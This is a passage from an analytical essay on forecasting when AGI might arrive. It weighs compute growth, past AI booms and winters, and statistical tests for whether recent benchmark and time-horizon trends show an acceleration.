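Attention is also the least useful of these measures for forecasting AGI. Conference attendance and patents can rise because a method works, because companies expect it to make money, or because it is fashionable, even when AGI is still a long way off.

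### From a trend to the chance of AGI

A break in compute is well supported, and breaks in performance are plausible for some fields at different dates. Neither is a measurement of the yearly chance of AGI. To get from compute to that chance, a forecaster has to make a further assumption. As long as the chances are small, the relationship is approximately

p = r × q

where p is the chance of AGI in a year, r is the number of times compute doubles that year, and q is the chance that any one doubling leads to AGI. The compute data show that r rose from about 0.56 to 2.14, nearly a fourfold increase. They contain no information about q.

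If q stayed the same, the yearly chance of AGI also rose nearly fourfold. Counting trials by compute from 1956 assumes a constant q, and a constant q gives no reason to discard the earlier failures.

But q may have fallen when r rose. Suppose AGI depends mainly on new ideas, which arrive at a steady pace however much companies spend on training. More doublings then happen between ideas, so each doubling is less likely to produce AGI. If q fell to about a quarter of its old value, the yearly chance did not change, despite the break in compute.

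A restart requires a third assumption, that q changed so much that its old value is almost useless for estimating the new one. Perhaps doubling the compute of a hand-written program did little, while doubling that of a deep network brings it closer to general ability. The compute record would look the same in all three cases, so a forecaster can't use it to determine which one is true.

Evidence about what each doubling achieves is more relevant. Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from larger scale. This shows that doublings improved language models, but not how much closer each improvement brought them to AGI. The same difficulty applies to any benchmark, because a system can do the tested task perfectly, such as classifying images, and be unable to do anything else.

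The break in compute may count against hypothesis A in the earlier mixture, under which there has been a single regime since 1956. But it hardly helps to choose between B, under which AGI became more likely, and C, under which only useful software became more likely. Companies would spend far more on training in either case, because useful software is profitable.

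## Earlier AI booms that were taken for new regimes

AI had two booms before deep learning, one from 1956 to the early 1970s and one in the 1980s. In both, leading researchers thought the field had found something fundamentally new, and governments or companies spent heavily on it. Both ended in funding cuts, now known as AI winters, with AGI still far off. A forecaster in either boom could have restarted the count of failures for much the same reasons people give today.

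### The first boom, 1956 to the early 1970s

AI research began cheaply. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Two participants, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had already worked with the programmer J. C. Shaw to write the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from a well-known treatise on mathematical logic. In 1957 they first ran the General Problem Solver, which could solve several kinds of puzzle. Both programs used heuristics, rules of thumb that greatly reduce searching but sometimes fail.

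Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a speech from November 1957, argued that this was a fundamental change. Until then, computers had handled only well-defined problems with a known method of solution. With heuristics, they could start on the vague problems that people solve by judgement. The speech announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted that within ten years a computer would:

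- be the world chess champion
- discover and prove an important new theorem
- write music that critics found beautiful
- provide the form for most theories in psychology

Simon and Newell admitted that there were still very few working examples. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that a computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997, and that it needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1957.

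The first boom also had a method of learning from examples. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusted its connections until it classified patterns correctly.

AI research began to receive large sums in 1962, when ARPA, the US defence research agency (later DARPA), opened an office for computing research. The AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a machine for punching cards. According to the National Research Council, AI later received about a third of the $2.3 million that MIT's Project MAC spent each year, and the money came with few specific goals.

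Some forecasts from these years were bold. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the MIT project, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would cause an explosive advance in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

### What ended it

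Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954 a program from Georgetown University and IBM translated simple, selected sentences from Russian quite well. The US government then spent about $20 million on translation and related research over ten years. Its advisory committee, ALPAC (1966), compared the 1954 output with four newer systems' translations of a real scientific article, and found the 1954 output more readable. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging" and saw no prospect of useful machine translation. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, these findings ended substantial US funding for some twenty years.

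Next, in 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks such as the perceptron could not do, and funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the whole field of AI. After two months of reading and discussion, he judged progress in speech recognition and translation to be very disappointing. He was harshest about research on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to hold the field together. The archive's introduction to the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) describes a loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted almost a decade. The government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. DARPA also reduced its AI funding around 1973.

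In each case, a method that worked on small, carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones. A demonstration in 1954 or 1957 therefore gave little idea of how the method would do on real work.

### How widespread was the optimism?

People often cite the first boom as a time when AI experts in general thought human-level machines were close. Muehlhauser (2016) checked this for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing well-known predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated it.

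Two of the most famous predictions are weaker evidence than they look. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

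The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, near the end of the boom. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, who had helped propose the Dartmouth workshop, was also doubtful. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, which he thought might be very hard to invent. No single component of this computer would have a simple job, and groups of components would do the work together, much as in a neural network.

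At the same 1961 discussion, John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, told John Pierce of Bell Laboratories that Pierce's view of computers was almost completely false. Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but said it was still possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. Pierce was not persuaded, and a few years later he chaired the committee that ended the translation boom.

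Muehlhauser guesses he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of research, especially if he had mostly talked to Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours, but admits hindsight makes this hard to judge. The published forecasts may make the field look more optimistic than it was, because most early papers gave no forecast and doubters had less reason to write one.

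Much of the best scepticism came from looking closely at the programs, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did in 1965. Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct. Davidson's isolated person could not have made them, but would not have needed them to doubt that AGI was close. Counting from 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/50, which is high by Davidson's standards, that person would have given AGI a 23% chance of arriving between the end of 1962 and Good's date of 1978.

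### Expert systems in the 1980s

An expert system applies a long list of if–then rules, which its builders usually collect by questioning specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used the best-known one, XCON (originally called R1), to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By 1986 XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

Other companies followed. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, which saved it about $10 million a year. Nearly every major US corporation had an AI group. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes for these figures, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, when it included hundreds of companies. That is growth of roughly 100% a year. By 1988 companies also owned perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines, computers designed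 to run the main programming language of AI.

Governments joined in. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The US answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over the next decade on chips, computer design and AI. Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's review.

McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues discussed the boom at a 1984 conference, while it was still growing (*The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the audience that there really had been a "discontinuity" in AI. Researchers had discovered that a program needs extensive knowledge of its subject as well as a general method of reasoning. This is close to what people now mean by a new regime.

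Drew McDermott of Yale University, who chaired the discussion, described a worst case in which, within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would give up, every startup would fail and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He thought even a milder version was unlikely. But the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, and a year later the Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI, according to the chronology in *AI winter*. The Fifth Generation project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s.

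There were signs of trouble in 1984. When an audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who knew XCON well, named several but couldn't say how much money the ones outside Digital were saving. Roger Schank of Yale worried that companies were filling their AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject, and would blame AI when those groups produced little.

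The basic problem was that a useful system needed too many rules, according to *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019). People had to write each one, so costs rose and work slowed as projects became more ambitious.

The 1980s AI boom was mostly not about AGI. Muehlhauser's main source of forecasts contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain and had little to do with expert systems. Older researchers who remembered the 1960s warned younger ones not to promise too much.

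Only the first boom is a clear case of prominent researchers expecting AGI within decades because of a new method. The second resembles hypothesis C, under which a new method makes useful software more likely but leaves AGI as far off as before. There have therefore been fewer false alarms about AGI than people often suppose. But the second boom also shows that an industry can grow several hundredfold because of a new AI method without getting noticeably closer to AGI.

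### Does the leading technique change every decade?

Hao looked for such changes in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the AI section of the online archive arXiv up to November 2018. Words connected with hand-written knowledge, such as "logic" and "rule", became less common in the early 2000s, while "data" and "performance" became more common. Neural networks competed with several other learning methods until the early 2010s and then became far more common. In the last few years of the data, mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly.

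Combining this with the field's earlier history, Hao gave each decade a leading technique:

| Period | Leading technique |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems, including expert systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities |
| 2000s | Support vector machines, which learn to separate categories |
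| 2010s | Neural networks again |

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, which would mean that the era of deep learning might soon end.

The deep learning era hasn't ended. TechTarget reported that in 2026 the magazine that had published Hao's analysis included in its list of ten things that mattered in AI the prediction that large language models might be followed by improved versions of themselves. Reinforcement learning did become more important, as Hao's data had suggested, but developers used it to train deep networks.

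The pattern of regular turnover was never well established. The archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of the papers, so the word counts can't confirm the first half of the table. The early rows are also debatable, since Simon and Newell's symbolic programs were at least as prominent in the 1960s as neural networks. But 14 years of deep learning isn't strong evidence against regular turnover. A leading technique with a 10% chance of losing its place each year would still have a 23% chance of lasting 14 years.

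Economies of scale might have slowed the turnover. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes how they can narrow research onto one technology, because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Deep learning has its own chips, software and trained engineers, which a rival would lack at first. But these advantages would keep researchers on deep learning whether or not it can lead to AGI, so its long life is weak evidence that it can. If it can't, Hao's list lengthens the record of failed approaches, which lowers the forecast in the hierarchical calculation described earlier.

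### Running the restart rule in 1985

A forecaster at the end of 1985 could have decided that expert systems had started a new regime in 1980. That year is a fairly good choice by the earlier criteria for a starting year. Few people had previously tried to build programs around large stores of specialist knowledge, and the lack of such knowledge plausibly explained why older programs had failed. Chandrasekaran's remark shows that people could also recognise the change at the time.

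With a first-trial probability of 1/50 and one trial per calendar year, the restarted count gives a chance of AGI within ten years of

10 / (50 + 5 + 9) = 15.6%

Counting from 1956 includes 29 failures instead of five and gives 11.4%. The next table, a new calculation, shows the effect of other first-trial probabilities. Its last two columns give the probability of 70 years without AGI, which is what happened, for a forecaster who never restarted the count and for one who restarted it in both 1980 and 2012.

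| First-trial probability | Ten-year forecast in 1985, count from 1956 | Ten-year forecast in 1985, count from 1980 | No AGI by the end of 2026, one regime | No AGI by the end of 2026, three regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 25% | 62.5% | 1.4% | 0.008% |
| 1/50 | 11.4% | 15.6% | 41% | 32% |
| 1/100 | 7.2% | 8.8% | 59% | 53% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 81% | 80% |

For the forecaster at 1/50 who restarted twice, the three regimes contain 24, 32 and 14 failures. The chance of getting through all of them without AGI is

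49/73 × 49/81 × 49/63 = 0.32

compared with 49/119, or 0.41, for a single regime. The actual record is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under a single regime as under three. Someone who had given the two views equal weight in 1956 would still give the second one 43%.

The earlier booms are therefore strong evidence against restarting with a high first-trial probability, but very weak evidence against restarting as such. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/50, a forecaster who restarted every ten years from 1956, as Hao's list of techniques might suggest, would have given the record a 27% chance. That forecaster would have predicted a 17% chance of AGI in the next decade seven times in a row, and it is not very surprising at those odds that AGI never arrived. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, two restarts make the record 174 times less likely.

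But a mistaken restart affects forecasts for a long time. The forecaster who restarted in 1980 would not have returned to an estimate of 11.4% until the end of 2009.

### The same evidence in 1985

The mixture of hypotheses A and B does worse in this test. In the earlier example, a 10% initial probability on a new regime starting in 2012 and a factor of 20 for recent progress gave a 10.2% chance of AGI within ten years. The same reasoning applied to expert systems at the end of 1985, with a new regime starting in 1980, would have given a higher chance, 11.7%.

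The factor of 20 would have been the mistake, because it assumes only a 5% chance of a boom under the old regime, and booms are more common than that. The 56 years before 2012 divide into four periods of 14 years, and at least two of them contained a large part of a boom. If the chance of a boom in such a period is about one half under hypothesis A, a boom since 2012 can be at most twice as likely under B. The ten-year forecast is then at most 4.6%.

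To go higher, a forecaster has to point to something about the present boom that the earlier ones lacked.

### What an observer in 1985 could not have claimed

Several common reasons for thinking that this time is different were available in 1985 or soon after:

| Reason given today | In the 1980s |
|---|---|
| AI companies' sales are growing very fast | Industry sales went from millions of dollars to billions |
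| Large companies have adopted AI | Nearly every major US corporation had an AI group |
| Governments are competing over AI | Japan, the US and Britain all had national programmes |
| Cheaper computing has made old ideas work | Minsky and Schank gave this explanation for expert systems |
| Leading researchers see a fundamental change | Chandrasekaran called the role of knowledge a discontinuity |
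| The public uses AI directly | Mostly specialists and company staff used expert systems |
| One system does many unrelated tasks | Each system needed its own rules |
| Systems improve predictably with size | Some people expected this, but nobody had measured it |
| Systems complete longer and longer tasks alone | Nobody had a comparable measure |

Revenue is the least useful of these because strong sales fit hypothesis C as well as B. AI companies sell far more now than the whole industry did in 1988, but the earlier boom also produced real economic value, including XCON's $40 million a year.

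Wide public use is somewhat better evidence, because people today can ask the same language model to translate a letter, explain a diagnosis and correct a program. AGI would need that versatility, which XCON lacked. DuPont's 100 systems saved an average of $100,000 each, but each one took a separate project to build.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete is relevant for a similar reason. Many jobs consist of long projects in which the worker has to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them. Task length would have meant little for XCON, because the program did one job and its builders had laid out the steps. When a general model completes longer tasks than its predecessor, the improvement is more likely to carry over to other work. But most measurements of task length use software tasks with clear goals, and many jobs have neither clear goals nor quick feedback.

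The most important difference is that deep learning has a long record of improving with scale, and the rapid growth in training compute shows that companies expect this to continue. Both earlier booms ended because success on small problems did not carry over to large ones. In 1984 Chandrasekaran complained that people looked at a few working systems and assumed that 30,000 rules or 50,000 units of knowledge would be enough for the rest. They had no evidence for this belief in scaling, and rules became harder to manage as they multiplied. An observer in 2012 would have had little evidence that deep learning improves with scale, so its scaling record is a better argument for dating the new regime from around 2020 than from AlexNet.

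Some of these features did appear in the first boom. Simon and Newell claimed in 1957 to have programs that learned, and the General Problem Solver was meant to be general. But it could handle only puzzles that its programmers had first described in a suitable form, and almost nobody used it for practical work.

Once a boom has ended, forecasters can always find ways in which the next one differs. Someone in 1985 could have said, correctly, that the first boom had no products or paying customers and that its researchers did not understand how much knowledge a program needs. AGI still did not follow. A forecaster should therefore give most weight to features that AGI would need, such as generality, and little to those that any successful technology would have.

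Two earlier booms are also too few to show that such features are rare when AGI is far off. If neither boom produced a widely useful general system, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4 chance that the next one would, even with AGI still distant. Generality would then be at most four times as likely under B as under A, and the ten-year forecast in the earlier example would be at most 5.9%. Justifying the earlier factor of 20 would require an argument, based on something other than the history of AI booms, that a system this general would be unlikely unless AGI were near.

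## Detecting a change of trend from a few years of data

Forecasters now have several consistent measures of how fast AI is improving, which nobody had in 1985, but most cover only a few years and fewer than twenty leading models. Such short records can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't, and they have also led researchers to expect a plateau that didn't come. People could therefore be mistaken if they date another regime from 2024 or 2025, when some of the measures suggest that progress sped up.

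### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely shows a long trend, because at first every model fails it and soon the best ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking many tests together. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each model has a single ability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D. The expected score is

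score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. A program then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale, as long as other models link them.

To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its a to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

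To look for an acceleration, the researchers fitted a line with one bend to the abilities of the leading models and estimated the date of the bend from the data. They reported an acceleration if the second slope was more than twice the first. In the real data, the line bends in April 2024 and the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of their threshold.

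The main analysis uses only models from 2023 onwards, so the slower trend covers little more than a year. The change also made little practical difference at first, since a forecaster who extended the old trend from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

### How often the method gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. With a realistic amount of noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long.

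The method also reported accelerations in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The quick detection is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that reports accelerations so readily will also catch real ones early. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

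The false-alarm rate limits how much a detection can change a forecaster's mind. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would be only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as likely when progress has sped up as when it hasn't. The table shows the effect on a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that progress has sped up.

| False-alarm rate | Largest possible likelihood ratio | Probability of a real acceleration after a detection |
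|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7.1 | 64% |
| 38% | 2.6 | 40% |
| 54% | 1.9 | 32% |

The break in April 2024 fell just short of the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold to include it would produce at least as many false alarms.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has models attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results:

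chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons, and the slope gives the horizon's doubling time.

METR's first estimate, from March 2025, was that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The data also hinted at a shift to about four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend:

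| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The original series included 33 models by then, but only 17 set a record when they came out. The revised series has 14 models, 11 of which set a record. For the trend since 2019, METR had to reuse the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

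In both columns, fits that start later show faster growth. An acceleration would produce this pattern, but the later fits also use fewer models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By those figures, most of the change came a year later than METR's first data had suggested.

Changing the tasks also affected the estimated doubling time since 2023, which fell by a fifth although the models were largely the same. Estimates for two versions of the earlier GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

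According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the doubling time for horizons was about 3.6 months by November 2026. At that pace horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

These figures can't simply be added to the old series, because the two come from different tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Joining that result to the 27 hours in November would give a doubling time of roughly eight months, more than twice METR's figure.

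A forecaster can also overreact to one new model. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), while noting that the result's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

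### Testing the curves on later data

How well a bend predicts data that wasn't used to fit it is a better test than how well it fits past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve this way, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that keep getting steeper. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

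Progress had sped up on three of the four measures tested: Epoch AI's index of general ability, METR's time horizons, and a combined score on mathematics tests. A separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep, fit the data best overall. But several of the other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress changed speed once or is speeding up continuously.

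The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can solve unusual machine learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools. It may have shown no acceleration because developers trained their models less for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too short to detect most changes.

This is stronger evidence than the single bend in April 2024, because a curve that merely follows noise in the early data tends to predict badly. But the samples are still tiny, and some curves had only four or five observations at the start of the test.

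### TasteVal and the choice of date

A later study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), looked for an acceleration in models' ability to plan research. It gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments, a coding agent that was the same for every model ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The study compared how much computing time the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much computing time as the expert has a compute multiplier of 2.

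Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate trends before and after December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. Before then, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Afterwards it doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0.

The fit uses 17 models and leaves out three that weren't among the leaders when they came out. Requiring at least three models on each side of a break still leaves up to 12 places to put it, so a date chosen because it fits best would have to meet the stricter threshold for searched dates.

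The date chosen for the change of trend also affects the estimate of the new doubling time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four models come out three months apart, and that the measured quantity has doubled 0, 0.5, 2 and 3.5 times by their respective releases. A line fitted to all four points gives a doubling time of 2.5 months. If the fast period starts with the second model instead, the doubling time is 2.0 months.

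Researchers calculate an interval for the doubling time by resampling their data many times and refitting the lines. If they chose the break date from the data, it is fairer to choose it again in each resample. The start of the fast period then varies between resamples, which usually makes the interval wider. Keeping the date fixed leaves out the uncertainty about when the break happened.

Even the published interval is wide. A doubling time of 5.0 months means fivefold growth a year, while 1.7 months means more than a hundredfold. Both are much faster than the old pace, so the interval is much stronger evidence that growth in this measure accelerated than it is for any particular growth rate.

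A new trend can change forecasts substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that a trend based on less than a year of data will continue.

### A plateau that didn't arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, came to the opposite conclusion from METR's original data. In February 2026 they fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025:

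h = L / (1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

Here d is the release date, L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and m is the date when growth begins to slow. In the best fit, m was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

An S-curve of this kind is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. The leading models around June 2025 had horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

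The S-curve fitted past data with an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. They had fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. When errors are in minutes, a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error for GPT-4, so the last few models determined most of the S-curve's shape.

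Later models soon passed the ceiling. METR had already estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out days after the last model in the S-curve's data. The interval for that estimate included the ceiling, but the interval for Opus 4.6 was entirely above it, with a lower end of 5.3 hours. Astral Codex Ten's list of trends that people wrongly expected to flatten begins with this projection and also includes the growth of solar power and the fall in birth rates.

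Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November data showed no sign of flattening. However, the underlying argument is that growth will stop without new breakthroughs, and continued growth doesn't refute that, because new breakthroughs may have sustained it. Ge and colleagues said they were offering a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

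A few years of data can suggest a false slowdown as well as a false acceleration. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a few points can't show where the ceiling is, and a small change in the latest results moves the estimate a long way.

### The scale can create the bend

All these tests depend on how researchers measure ability. Temperature has a natural scale, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no such scale, so a jump in a score could reflect a small improvement or a large one. Stretching one part of the scale can create or remove a bend in the trend.

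In TasteVal, whether progress accelerates depends on which of two reasonable measures is used. The compute multiplier, which reflects how quickly a model reaches a good result, shows an acceleration. The models' final scores relative to the expert, taken from the same runs, show none and doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

METR's scale may be uneven too. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

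The leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. This growth is beyond the easy stretch and amounts to a doubling about every 3.7 months, though that rate is based on just two uncertain estimates.

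A different definition of the time horizon can change the estimated pace even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as people. With this definition, METR's data give a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months under METR's own definition over the same period.

### Which conclusions hold up

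The rapid growth of METR's horizons is the most secure result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that affects all horizons equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

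Growth can be fast without the growth rate increasing. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon idea to WeirdML, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take people. A single exponential fitted to ten leading models from June 2023 to February 2026 has a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. A forecaster who looked only at this series would see rapid progress but no new regime starting in 2024.

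Given Epoch AI's results, progress on programming and mathematics tests has probably accelerated since reasoning models appeared, but the acceleration may not extend to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark projections with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Four months at one company is an even shorter record than the ones Naam criticises, but the gap in task length is too large to dismiss as noise.

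The exact dates are the least reliable results. The benchmark scale suggests the trend changed in April 2024, and TasteVal suggests December 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a third date, October 2025. Using Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, METR found that progress since then had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for this estimate and a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change, but outsiders can't check this explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

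### Is agreement independent confirmation?

Several series point to faster progress from 2024, which makes it less likely that a flaw in any one test produced the result. But the series include many of the same models, so one unusually good model raises the benchmark scale, the mathematics score and METR's horizons together. Epoch AI's mathematics score and the benchmark scale also both include FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Across models that have both measurements, the benchmark scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

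This overlap weakens the evidence from agreement between series. If two independent series each had a 38% chance of a false alarm, both would give one only 14% of the time, and agreement between them could be up to 6.9 times as likely with a real acceleration as without. If the two series always rose and fell together, the second would add nothing and the ratio could be at most 2.6, as with one series. Treating four such series as independent would give a ratio of up to 48, which is more than the factor of 20 in the earlier example about 2012, even though a few good models could account for all of the agreement.

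## The sample-size objection

If the deep learning era began in 2012, it covers 14 of the 70 years since 1956. A common objection to restarting the count is that 14 years are too small a sample to outweigh the other 56. The objection combines four claims:

1. Deep learning is a single case, and no group of similar cases shows how often such a method leads to AGI, or how soon.
2. Nobody has built AGI in these 14 years, so the yearly chance could be almost anything.
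3. The 14 years share one method and one investment boom, so they amount to far fewer than 14 separate observations.
4. People chose the starting year after they had seen the progress, which makes the date look better supported than it is.

### A single case

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the first claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but AI forecasters have no comparable set of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about human extinction, but they count the development of superintelligent AI among the main uncertainties. In their view, we can learn nothing about it from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or fatal accidents.

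They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but would also have been another example of a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency.

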